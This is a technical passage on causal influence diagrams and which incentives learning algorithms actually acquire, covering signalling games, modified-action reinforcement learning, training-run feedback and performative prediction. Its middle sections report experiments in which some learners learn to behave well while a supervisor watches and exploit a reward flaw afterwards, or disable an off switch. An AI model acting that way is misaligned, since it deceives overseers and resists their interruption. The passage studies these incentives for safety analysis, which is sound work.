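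Let $n$ inputs be independent random signs, and suppose the target is the product of some unknown subset of them. For any one weight, let $g(z)$ be the rate at which the average decision on input $z$ changes with that weight. The gradient of expected utility is the correlation between $g$ and the target. The $2^n$ possible products are uncorrelated with one another and together they span all functions of the inputs, so the squares of these correlations add up to $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$. On average over the possible targets, the squared gradient is therefore only

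$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}{2^n}.$$

With twenty inputs that is about a millionth of $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$, which sampling noise easily hides. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah made an argument of this kind in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). However, Barak, Edelman and colleagues later found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that standard networks do learn the product of a few inputs out of many, typically improving suddenly after a long stretch near chance. The number of training steps still grows steeply with the number of inputs in the product.

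The averaging argument applies to a learner that doesn't know which inputs to multiply. In Lemma 28, every input that varies belongs to the product, so a network built to multiply its inputs would have no difficulty. But the published model is a poor choice for an ordinary network and a diagram with many colliders.

### An easier model of the same graph

Nothing obliges anyone to use it. Keep the graph with one collider and replace the product by a sum:

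$$W=S_0,\qquad O=S_0+S_1,\qquad U=S_1\cdot D.$$

Now $O-W=S_1$, so the linear rule $D=\operatorname{sign}(O-W)$ is optimal and earns 1. Without $W$, the agent can infer $S_1$ half the time, when $O$ is $2$ or $-2$, and has to guess the other half, when $O$ is 0, so the best it can earn is 0.5. The value of information of $W$ is therefore 0.5.

The gradient at zero weights is no longer zero. Its component for the weight $c$ on $O$ is half the average of $S_1(S_0+S_1)$, which is $\tfrac12$. Its component for the weight $a$ on $W$ is still zero, but becomes nonzero as soon as $c$ changes.

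Gradient flow from zero weights in fact reaches the optimum. The constant $b$ stays at zero by symmetry. Let $\lambda=2c+a$ be the log-odds on the right decision when the hidden signs agree, and $\mu=-a$ the log-odds when they differ. Writing $\kappa(x)$ for $1-\tanh^2(x/2)$, which shrinks as $x$ moves away from zero, the equations are

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\tfrac12\,\kappa(\lambda),\qquad \frac{d\mu}{dt}=\tfrac14\bigl(\kappa(\mu)-\kappa(\lambda)\bigr).$$

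1. At the start $\lambda=\mu=0$, and only $\lambda$ rises.
2. Once $\lambda>\mu$, the second equation makes $\mu$ rise as well. The lead never disappears, because wherever the two are equal $\lambda$ is rising and $\mu$ is standing still.
3. Suppose $\mu$ levelled off at a finite value. Its rate of change would go to zero, so $\lambda$ would have to approach the same value, and $c=(\lambda+\mu)/2$ would level off too. But the first equation would then keep $c$ rising at a positive rate, which is a contradiction.
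4. Both log-odds therefore grow without limit, and the policy becomes right in every context.

The learned value of information of $W$ is then at least 0.5, since no policy without $W$ earns more than 0.5. The limit policy also responds to $W$, because if $W$ were held constant, the decision could depend only on $O$ and could again earn at most 0.5. If a variable upstream of $W$ also feeds into $O$, the model needs one more rule, that $O$ is 0 whenever $S_0$ is 0, so that setting the upstream variable to 0 removes the information from both observations.

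One linear rule is still optimal for longer chains, because with $O_i=S_{i-1}+S_i$ the alternating sum $O_m-O_{m-1}+\cdots\pm W$ equals $S_m$. The observations without $W$ fail to reveal $S_m$ only if every $O_i$ is 0. The probability of this, $2^{-m}$, is the value of information of $W$. It falls to about 0.001 for ten colliders, but completeness requires only that it be positive. The proof above covers gradient ascent on utility with one collider. For longer chains, a linear classifier that is given the correct answer after each attempt cannot get stuck, wherever it starts, because its log-likelihood has no suboptimal local maxima.

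The additive model also works for a softmax table, which has to learn one best decision for each of four equally likely contexts. The same model therefore shows the incentive for both kinds of learner, which is the stronger version of completeness for a class.

Whether a linear learner succeeds depends at least as much on its inputs as on its update rule. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves a related result for a single bandit problem in which actions share features. The policy almost surely converges to the best action under certain conditions on how the actions' features overlap. A tabular policy is the special case with no overlap.

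Refuting completeness for a learner requires showing that it lacks the incentive in every model of the graph, not just the published one. This is true of some learning rules, such as one that never updates and starts from a policy that ignores its observations, which has no response incentives in any model.

### Several decisions

When a diagram has more than one decision, the model has to make each decision useful in a way that no other decision can replace. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) solved this problem for *soluble* diagrams in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. The decisions in a soluble diagram can be ordered so that the best rule for each one doesn't depend on the rules used for earlier ones. A diagram is always soluble if the agent remembers everything it has seen and done, and some diagrams with forgetful agents are soluble too.

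The graphical check adds an extra parent $\Pi_i$ to each decision $D_i$, standing for the rule used there. The diagram is soluble if, for some ordering,

$$\Pi_j\perp \mathbf{U}^{D_i}\mid \mathrm{Pa}^{D_i}\cup\{D_i\}\qquad\text{for all } j<i.$$

The criterion extends the minimal reduction. Nonrequisite arrows into decisions are deleted one at a time until none is left, and the smaller diagram is checked again after each deletion because removing one useless observation can make another useless. A chance node $X$ has positive value of information for $D$ in some model if and only if the arrow $X\to D$ remains. The restriction to chance nodes is necessary. If two decisions affect utility and the later one observes the earlier, the arrow between them can remain, but the agent gains nothing by remembering its earlier choice when it can always make the same good choice.

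For the completeness proof, van Merwijk and colleagues start from the single-decision model, in which utility depends on whether $D$ knows a hidden bit. This model fails if a later decision $D'$ can also learn the bit and report it, because utility is then the same whatever $D$ does. They therefore give $D'$ a separate task. A source holds several random bits, and $D$ determines which of them $D'$ sees. $D'$ then names a position and states the bit there. Utility increases by 1 if the bit is correct, so the best policy for $D'$ is to report exactly what it saw. The position it names then reveals what $D$ chose, and utility increases by another 1 if that choice matches $X$. The total is 2 if $D$ observes $X$ and less than 2 if it doesn't.

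The general proof arranges such tests in a tree, with one test for each observation that another test's path passes through. It duplicates variables where paths overlap, so that the tests don't interfere, and then solves the model backwards. The last decision has to copy its information. Given that, the decision before it has to do the same, and so on back to $D$.

A learner can follow the same order. It starts with every decision random and trains only the last one, using a softmax table. Every possible context occurs, and by solubility the expected payoff of each choice in each context does not depend on the policies for earlier decisions. Training the last decision therefore means solving a fixed set of bandit problems, and it converges. The learner then holds that decision's limit policy fixed, trains the decision before it, and continues backward. The result is an optimal policy, so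 $X$ has positive learned value of information in van Merwijk and colleagues' model. The criterion is complete for this learner from any finite initial scores.

Most systems train all their decisions at once. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) proves that a softmax table with separate scores for each time step also converges in that case, provided the agent observes the current state at each decision. Agents in soluble diagrams may observe less, so the theorem doesn't settle whether training converges for them.

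### A message without a meaning

Solubility fails in a very small example. One decision sees a state of the world and sends a message, and a second decision sees only the message and has to act:

- state → message → act
- state → utility, and act → utility

The two decisions could belong to two people with the same interests, or to one forgetful person who leaves a note. Utility is 1 if the act fits the state. The receiver's best response to a message depends on the sender's code, so the receiver's best rule can't be found before the sender's rule is known. On the graph, the message is a collider between the sender's rule and the state, and observing it opens a path from that rule to utility. The sender's best rule can't be found first either, because the receiver's rule affects utility through the act.

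Carey and colleagues report that none of the existing criteria determines whether the message can have value of information here. They showed that it can, using a model in which the state is a fair coin and the agent can earn 1 with the message and 0.5 without it.

A learner has to find a code before it can earn that payoff. Researchers have studied this problem in *signalling games*, mostly with *replicator dynamics*, in which the share of each strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The multiplication rule from the grade example is a step-by-step version of these dynamics. A strategy is a complete rule, such as "send message 1 in state 1 and message 2 in state 2", and its share is the probability the learner gives it.

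If the two states are equally likely, almost every starting point leads to perfect communication. Huttegger proved this in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (2007) for a single population whose members both send and receive. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues reached the same result in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (2009) for separate senders and receivers, a setup closer to two decisions with their own policies.

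Huttegger proved that when the states have unequal probabilities, a set of starting points with positive volume never reaches a shared code. *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* (Hofbauer and Huttegger, 2008) describes where those starting points end up. To see why they don't reach a code, let state 1 have probability 0.8, and suppose the sender puts a share $\alpha$ of its probability on one code and the rest on the opposite code. A receiver who trusts the first code is right with probability $\alpha$, one who trusts the opposite code is right with probability $1-\alpha$, and one who ignores the message and always acts for state 1 is right with probability 0.8. When $\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, the receiver does best by ignoring the message, and the sender then gains nothing by settling on a code.

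From such starts the learner earns 0.8 in the limit, which it could also earn without any message. The learned value of information is zero, although the optimal value is 0.2. In Huttegger's simulations, as one state becomes nearly certain, almost as many starts fail as succeed.

With more states, partial failures occur even when the states are equally likely. In simulations with three states, Huttegger and colleagues found that about 4.7% of starting points led to two states sharing a message, for a payoff of $\tfrac23$. *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (Pawlowitsch, 2008) shows that replicator dynamics can get trapped in this way, with one message for several states or several messages for one state. Hofbauer and Huttegger note that the payoff in such traps can become arbitrarily small as the number of states grows.

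These traps are fragile. Inside one, nothing pushes back against random drift, and Huttegger points out that drift can eventually carry the population to a point from which communication takes over. Hofbauer and Huttegger added *mutation*, which keeps every strategy in play much as exploration does for a learner. For two states whose likelier one has probability $p$, and small mutation rates $\epsilon$ for the sender and $\delta$ for the receiver, almost every start leads close to perfect communication if

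$$\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}\geq(2p-1)^2.$$

For $p=0.8$ the right side is 0.36, so equal exploration rates are enough. If the receiver explores much less than the sender, a stable state with almost no communication remains.

Softmax gradient learning may escape the trap without that help. Under replicator dynamics, the receiver stops using the message exponentially fast, so the total push on the sender towards either code is limited. With softmax scores, the receiver's remaining sensitivity to the message shrinks only like $1/t$, so the pushes add up to something like $\log t$, which grows without limit. They favour whichever code is already ahead. This suggests that the sender eventually drifts out of the trap, though it could take extremely long, and this rough calculation is not a proof.

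### Some starts, almost all starts, every start

The signalling game gives three different verdicts on whether replicator dynamics finds a use for the message, depending on which starts count.

| Communication develops from | Equally likely states | Unequal states |
|---|---|---|
| some start | yes | yes |
| almost every start | yes | no |
| every start that gives each strategy positive probability | no | no |

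Completeness requires only one model in which the message has learned value of information. Under the "almost every" reading, the model with equally likely states meets this requirement, so the failures with unequal states do not refute completeness. Those failures still matter for particular systems, because their designers can't choose how often each state occurs.

Under the "every" reading, no model of this graph meets the requirement. If the learner starts with equal probabilities for all strategies, the messages are interchangeable, and a learning rule that treats all labels alike and has no random noise keeps them that way. The sender then sends each message equally often in every state, so the receiver never learns anything from them. This holds for any states, probabilities and payoffs, under both softmax gradient flow and replicator dynamics. The single-decision criteria, by contrast,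 remain complete even under the "every" reading, because a softmax table reaches the optimum in the published models from every start with finite scores.

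## When the diagram must include the learning algorithm

The results so far assume that the learner is converging to the best policy for the process in the diagram, and that training episodes don't affect one another. Some common algorithms converge to the best policy for a different process, and others change the data they will later learn from. In both cases the incentives depend on facts that a diagram of the environment leaves out. Arguments and worked examples below without a named source are new.

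### Commands and executed actions

In a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent in some state picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The model assumes that the action the agent picks is always executed. Langlois and Everitt (2021) drop this assumption in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their *modified-action* process adds a function $\mathcal{P}_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This function can describe a faulty actuator or a supervisor who overrides dangerous actions. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe an overseer who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

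Four learners can behave quite differently in such a process. *Black-box search*, such as an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that earn the most. The other three keep a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward after executing $a$ in $s$. After each step they move the entry for the executed action towards

$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Their policies favour the action with the highest entry. They differ only in the next action $a'$ that they plug in:

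- *Q-learning* uses the action with the highest entry in the table.
- *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the policy.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that is actually executed.

Suppose a robot arm has two crossed wires, so that nine times in ten it releases when commanded to grip and grips when commanded to release. The robot first chooses between going to a bin and doing another job that earns 0.5. At the bin, an executed grip earns 1 and an executed release earns 0. Ignoring discounting, the four learners end up as follows.

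| Learner | First choice | Command at the bin | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box search | bin | release | 0.9 |
| Q-learning | bin | grip | 0.1 |
| Virtual Sarsa | bin | grip | 0.1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | other job | grip | 0.5 |

All three tables correctly record that an executed grip is worth 1, so all three learners command a grip. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa also value the trip to the bin at 1, as if the wiring were fine. Empirical Sarsa values the trip at 0.1, the average reward actually obtained there, and takes the other job.

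Langlois and Everitt prove the general pattern in four propositions. A policy maximises reward in the black-box sense exactly when it is optimal for the modified process. It solves Q-learning's equations exactly when it is optimal for the unmodified process, and the same holds for virtual Sarsa. The fourth proposition is weaker. For any fixed policy, empirical Sarsa's table gives the true value of executing an action now and letting the modification operate from then on. But the policy picks the highest entry as if the chosen action were certain to be executed, so it accounts for later modifications but not the current one.

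These results depend on the algorithm recording the executed action. If the robot's software recorded the command instead, the crossed wires would be an ordinary part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to command "release". Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can choose between the two treatments only when the modification depends solely on the policy's behaviour in the current state.

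### Equations with no solution, or with two

Empirical Sarsa may have nothing to converge to. In a counterexample from Langlois and Everitt, there is one state and three actions. "Stop" pays 2 and ends the episode, "crash" pays −2 and ends it, and "continue" pays 1 and returns to the same state, with $\gamma=0.9$. The modification applies only to a policy that continues with certainty, and it turns that action into a crash. If the policy continues with probability $\alpha<1$ and otherwise stops, then continuing is worth

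$$\frac{2.8-1.8\alpha}{1-0.9\alpha}>2,$$

so the policy ought to continue with certainty. (The published formula differs slightly, but leads to the same conclusion.) Once it does, continuing is worth only $1-0.9\times2=-0.8$, and stopping is better. No policy is consistent with its own table.

The limit set is misleading here too. A learner that always explores a little never triggers the modification, so its policy approaches "always continue" and its payoff approaches 10. But the limit policy would crash at once and get −2. The earlier argument that utility in the limit matches the utility of the limit policy is valid only if utility varies continuously with the policy, and with this modification it does not.

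The convergence theorem also needs some care. Langlois and Everitt state it for any rule that picks the next action $a'$. If the rule converges, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, every pair of state and executed action keeps occurring, and the equations have a solution, then the solution is unique and the table converges to it with probability one. However, the proof assumes that the rule picks the same $a'$ from the current table as from the solution. This doesn't affect the result for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, because the largest entry in a state can't change by more than the entry that changes most, so both still converge to the optimum of the unmodified process.

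For empirical Sarsa the step can fail. In an example with the same three actions, a faulty brake turns "stop" into "crash" nine times in ten. If the policy always continues, continuing is worth 10 and stopping 2, so the policy keeps continuing. If the policy always commands "stop", the state is worth $0.1\times2-0.9\times2=-1.6$, and continuing is worth $1-0.9\times1.6=-0.44$. That is less than the 2 an executed stop is still worth, so the policy keeps commanding "stop". Both policies are solutions, and which one the learner reaches can depend on its starting table and on luck early in training. The worse policy gets −1.6 per episode, when 10 was available.

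Trying every *command* now and then may not satisfy the requirement that every pair keeps occurring, because a supervisor may block one of the actions every time.

### A simulated overseer

Langlois and Everitt tested the four learners in an environment where an agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. One time in ten, it ends up in the one it did not choose. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent reaches reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

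The table shows the policies that the algorithms reached in all 100 training runs, together with the payoffs that follow from the rules.

| Learner | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit (aborted) | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit (aborted) | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

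An agent that went to reality and did the task honestly would get 1.8. The three table-based learners began with this honest behaviour because of how the software broke ties, and training made them worse. Only black-box search learned to behave well under observation and exploit the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the safest of the four, despite earning the least, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

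The same division appeared in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can disable an off switch before a supervisor uses it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that takes modifications of its actions into account avoids damage to itself but also resists interruption.

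The difference isn't explained by whether an algorithm learns from its own current behaviour ("on-policy") or can learn from any behaviour ("off-policy"), because virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ends up with the same result as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Another experiment tested REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, on a problem with rewards 1, 0 and −1 where the modification favours the actions the policy makes *unlikely*. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, below the −0.46 of the table-based learners and far below the 0.55 of the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt left explaining its behaviour to future work. The earlier convergence results for softmax policy gradients therefore can't be extended to modified actions without a new proof.

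*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies a version of the model to drones and adds a rule for when a supervisor hands back control after taking over.

### Using the old criteria on a substitute diagram

Langlois and Everitt draw a separate influence diagram for each objective, always with $\mathcal{P}_A$ as a variable and the choice of a whole policy as the decision. For black-box search, $\mathcal{P}_A$ has arrows to the executed actions, and the diagram allows two kinds of response to it. A response here is a change in the policy when somebody changes $\mathcal{P}_A$ and trains again, so these are retrained interventions. An *adversarial policy incentive* favours policies that avoid triggering the modification, for instance by looking harmless to an overseer. An *adversarial state incentive* favours steering the world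 into states where the modification matters less, for instance by disabling an off switch. For Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, there are no arrows from $\mathcal{P}_A$ to the actions, and neither incentive is possible.

Call the second kind of drawing a *substitute diagram*: it describes the process whose optimum the learner reaches, which need not be the process it acts in. Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the true model, with diagram $\mathcal{G}$, and $\mathcal{M}'$ for the substitute model, with diagram $\mathcal{G}'$. Suppose that for every model of $\mathcal{G}$, training ends in policies that are optimal for $\mathcal{M}'$:

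$$\Omega(\mathcal{M},\pi_0)\subseteq\Pi^*(\mathcal{M}').$$

For a single decision, the earlier arguments then go through, but each question needs the right diagram.

We first consider frozen responses. As before, we assume that every context has a unique best decision, now evaluated under $\mathcal{M}'$, and that interventions stay on support.

1. The limit policy depends only on the observations that are requisite in $\mathcal{G}'$, since it is optimal there.
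2. An intervention on $X$ takes place in the real world, so it spreads along the arrows of $\mathcal{G}$.
3. The policy can therefore respond to $X$ only if $\mathcal{G}$ has a directed path from $X$ to one of those requisite observations, or if $X$ is one itself.

The test is to take the true diagram, delete the arrows into the decision that are nonrequisite in the *substitute* diagram, and look for a path from $X$ to $D$. Using the same diagram for both steps could give a wrong answer.

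Completeness also requires that the models used to prove it for $\mathcal{G}'$ arise as substitutes for some true model. This holds with modified actions, because a true model with a working actuator is its own substitute.

The substitute diagram correctly shows whether observing or controlling $X$ would raise the objective that training optimises, but that objective can differ from what the system earns. Suppose half the items at the robot's bin need gripping and half need releasing, and the robot earns 1 when it executes the right action. A Q-learner that can't see the item earns 0.5. One that can see it always commands the right action, but the crossed wires turn that into the wrong one nine times in ten, so it earns 0.1. The value of information is therefore $+0.5$ in the substitute model but $0.1-0.5=-0.4$ in reality. The fault also has no path to utility in the substitute diagram, although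 repairing it would raise the sighted learner's real payoff from 0.1 to 1.

The test for instrumental control incentives also means different things on the true diagram and the substitute diagram. On the true diagram, it shows whether influence through $X$ matters to real utility, and it remains exact for every learner because its proof works for any policy. That influence matters in the off-switch world, for Q-learning as much as for black-box search, yet Q-learning leaves the switch alone. A designer has to apply the test to the substitute diagram to find out whether training optimised that influence.

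Empirical Sarsa has no substitute of this kind. Langlois and Everitt note that its full objective is not a well-defined optimisation problem, so no diagram with a single decision can represent it. They could draw only its first step, with the later policy held fixed. This partial diagram allows an adversarial state incentive but not an adversarial policy incentive, which matches the experiments.

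### The training-run diagram

A substitute diagram still describes one episode. When a learner changes its own future data, the diagram has to span several. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy in episode $t$, $D_t$ its decision, $S_t$ the state of the environment (such as users' opinions), $Z_t$ the data that the episode yields, and $U_t$ the utility. The *training-run diagram* has these arrows:

- $\pi_t\to D_t$ and $S_t\to D_t$
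- $S_t\to U_t$ and $D_t\to U_t$
- $S_t$, $D_t$ and $U_t\to Z_t$
- $Z_t\to\pi_{t+1}$ and $\pi_t\to\pi_{t+1}$
- $S_t\to S_{t+1}$ and $D_t\to S_{t+1}$

If episodes are separate, the last line is missing and each $S_t$ is a fresh draw. A diagram of one episode contains only the first two lines. The full diagram adds three kinds of path from today's decision:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&D_t\to Z_t\to\pi_{t+1}\to D_{t+1} && \text{(through the learner)}\\
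&D_t\to S_{t+1}\to U_{t+1} && \text{(through the environment)}\\
&D_t\to S_{t+1}\to Z_{t+1}\to\pi_{t+2} && \text{(through both)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The path through the learner exists even when episodes are separate, because an agent's actions determine what it observes. *RL-IF* (2026) traces the influence of single training samples in online reinforcement learning. It separates a sample's effect on the next update from its later effect, through the updated policy, on which samples are collected. In a simulated landing task, some samples looked harmful to the next update but were beneficial in the long run.

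*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) uses a field experiment to describe the same path in a deployed recommender. A recommender that rarely shows a user some category learns little about the user's taste for it. A temporary campaign promoting that category creates the missing data, and the feed can stay different after the campaign ends because the recommender has learned from the responses. An analyst who treated the campaign as a frozen intervention would expect the feed to return to normal.

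Other parts of a system may also learn from the data. The redesigned recommender from the first section earns reward for predicted clicks instead of real ones, which removes the path through influenced opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) shows that this recommender may still adapt to its influence on users, depending on where the click model came from. If engineers fitted the model to past data on how users react to recommendations, a change in how opinions shift would change the click model and, through it, the recommender's policy. The diagram of one episode looks the same wherever the click model came from.

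The paper shows such dependencies by giving every variable a second node for its *mechanism*, the rule that generates it, and drawing arrows between mechanisms. It concludes that the graphical criteria are reliable only when no arrow runs into the mechanism of a non-decision variable. A click model fitted to users' reactions violates this condition because its mechanism depends on the mechanism that generates those reactions.

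The paper also examines an *actor-critic* system, in which a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. If a modeller treats only the critic as a decision-maker, the graph shows no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward, because the critic is trained only to predict accurately, even though the system as a whole steers both. A coarser diagram that merges the actor and critic into one agent does show the incentive, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats that diagram as a valid abstraction of the detailed one.

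### Incentives hidden from a learner

Krueger and colleagues coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learning algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. In the training-run diagram, this is the arrow $D_t\to S_{t+1}$. The shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the collision it predicted. An incentive that is present but not revealed, in the terms introduced earlier, is *hidden* from the learner, meaning that the environment rewards the behaviour but the learner doesn't learn it.

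Krueger and colleagues' second test, from 2020, is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −½. They set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect, leaving the incentive to cooperate hidden.

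With plain REINFORCE, the agent almost always defected. Adding an outer loop of population-based training, which copies the better learners over the worse ones, often produced agents that mostly cooperated, especially with large populations and frequent copying. When the outer loop instead used REINFORCE on the summed reward of the last $T$ steps, cooperation appeared only for $T>1$. The inner learner was short-sighted throughout, but an outer loop that sums reward over several steps can favor cooperation because the sum includes its later benefits.

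Population-based training produced cooperation even when it ranked learners on a single step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggested that population-based training also picks up a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, and so is benefiting now. To test whether this correlation could be enough, they ran Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on the future. The agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in 3 of the 5 runs they show, and in 10 of 30 runs in a larger set. It did so only when it started in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

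A short calculation accounts for the numbers. Let $p$ be the share of steps on which the agent cooperates, and $k$ the share on which it cooperates just after defecting. In the long run it switches equally often in the other direction. The average rewards recorded for the two actions are then

$$Q(\text{cooperate})=-\frac{k}{p},\qquad Q(\text{defect})=-\frac12+\frac{k}{1-p}.$$

If moves were independent, $k$ would be $p(1-p)$ and the average for defecting would be higher by exactly ½. The two averages are equal when $k=\tfrac12p(1-p)$, that is, when the agent switches half as often as it would if its moves were independent. Both are then $-\tfrac12(1-p)$. Krueger and colleagues report that both estimates stayed near −0.07 in the cooperative runs, which gives $p=0.86$, in the middle of the observed range. The agent stays near the tie because each spell of defection soon lowers the average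 for defecting.

They tried *context swapping* as a remedy, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the baseline in both unit tests, though with ten learners and copying at every step, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article raises users' interest in its topic and makes them more or less likely to return. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%; below that, recommenders trained this way caused less shift than ordinary ones. Context swapping didn't help, perhaps because the copies of the environment diverge. All the experiments used very small models and an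 environment where shift was certain to occur, so they show that an outer loop can reveal an incentive, but not how often it does in deployed systems.

### One diagram, two verdicts

The prisoner's dilemma shows why no test that reads only the environment's diagram can be exact for every learner. Its reward splits into two utility nodes, $A_t$ for the cost of the current action and $B_t$ for the benefit from the previous one:

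- $D_t\to A_t$
- $D_t\to S_{t+1}\to B_{t+1}$

Training *uses* the influence on $S$ if replacing the function that generates $S$, and retraining from the same start, changes the limit policies. Suppose two softmax learners do gradient ascent with exact gradients. One maximizes the expected reward of the current step, $A_t+B_t$, treating the past as fixed. The other maximizes the average reward over a long run, as an outer loop might.

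1. $B_t$ doesn't descend from $D_t$, so the first learner's gradient involves only $A_t$. Changing how $S$ works leaves its whole trajectory the same, in every model of this graph. An exact test for this learner must return "no".
2. In the model of the prisoner's dilemma, the second learner's average reward is $\tfrac12p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the probability of cooperating, so it learns to cooperate. If $S$ becomes a constant, only the cost remains and it learns to defect. An exact test for this learner must return "yes".
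3. Both learners face the same graph and the same variable, so a test that reads nothing else returns the same answer for both, and is wrong about one of them.

The same argument applies to modified actions. Rewiring the robot changes the policy that black-box search finds but never the one that Q-learning converges to. A designer can still settle for a test that is sound for both learners by returning "yes" whenever a path exists, but for Q-learning the test will give false positives, reporting incentives that no model of the diagram produces.

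Including the training run in the diagram only partly solves the problem. If the first learner uses sampled rewards, $B_{t+1}$ enters the data and so has a path to later policies. It adds noise to each update, but the noise averages out. A separation test on a graph with one node for each variable at each time step would detect the path but not the cancellation, because the cancellation depends on what the update does with the data.

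### Stable points and optimal points

Research on *performative prediction* studies the same feedback for models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them likelier to default. Let $R(\phi,\theta)$ be the expected loss of model $\theta$ on the data that arise when model $\phi$ is in use. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the data it produces, and *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss once its effect on the data counts too:

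$$\theta_{\text{stable}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}R(\theta_{\text{stable}},\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{opt}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}R(\theta,\theta).$$

In the main example of "Performative Prediction", a feature $X$ is $1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts that the outcome is 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$. The actual probability is $\tfrac12+(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)X$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback from the model to the outcome. With squared error, the stable point, where retraining leaves $\theta$ unchanged, is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. The optimum, which minimizes the error after accounting for the effect of $\theta$ on the outcome, is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

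Let $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$. Retraining from $\theta=0$ gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable point 0.25. The optimum is $\tfrac13$, with a loss of 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point. The optimal model's predictions are more extreme than the data warrant because they make outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining adapts the model to the shift it has caused but does not optimize for that shift.

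The loss in this example is $R(\phi,\theta)=\tfrac14-2(\mu+\varepsilon\phi)\theta+\theta^2$, and its derivative shows exactly what separates the two learners:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}R(\theta,\theta)=\underbrace{-2\varepsilon\theta}_{\text{effect on the data}}+\underbrace{2\theta-2(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)}_{\text{fit to the data}}.$$

Retraining brings the second term to zero without taking the first into account. At the stable point the first term is −0.1, so the learner could still gain by steering outcomes further. The retraining test from the prisoner's dilemma would not distinguish a learner that adapts to its influence from one that optimises it. Changing $\varepsilon$ moves both the stable point and the optimum, so by that test both learners use the influence.

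A substitute diagram can answer the second question. A stable model is optimal for a fixed set of data, so its substitute diagram has no arrow from prediction to outcome. In that diagram, the prediction therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the outcome. If the learner reaches the performative optimum instead, the arrow stays and the incentive is possible. The prediction can still affect the outcome without such an incentive. In the example, the retrained model still raises the chance of a positive outcome for $X=1$ from 0.70 to 0.75.

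The right diagram depends on the learning algorithm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists repeated retraining and ordinary stochastic gradient descent among the methods that aim at stability. The methods it lists as aiming at optimality include those that estimate the gradient of the full loss, including the model's effect on the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that stable points are easier to find and certify, and that the main algorithms only require retraining. The cut diagram therefore applies to the most common practice.

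Retraining has to converge for this to work. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\gamma$) and the feedback is weak enough ($\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how much the gradient changes with the data). In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) remove the restriction on the feedback by allowing a random mixture of models. If a learner's average loss eventually matches that of the best single model in hindsight, a random choice among all the models it has deployed is approximately stable, however people react to the predictions. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) extend the concepts of stable and optimal points to data that also drift for outside reasons, so these points move over time.

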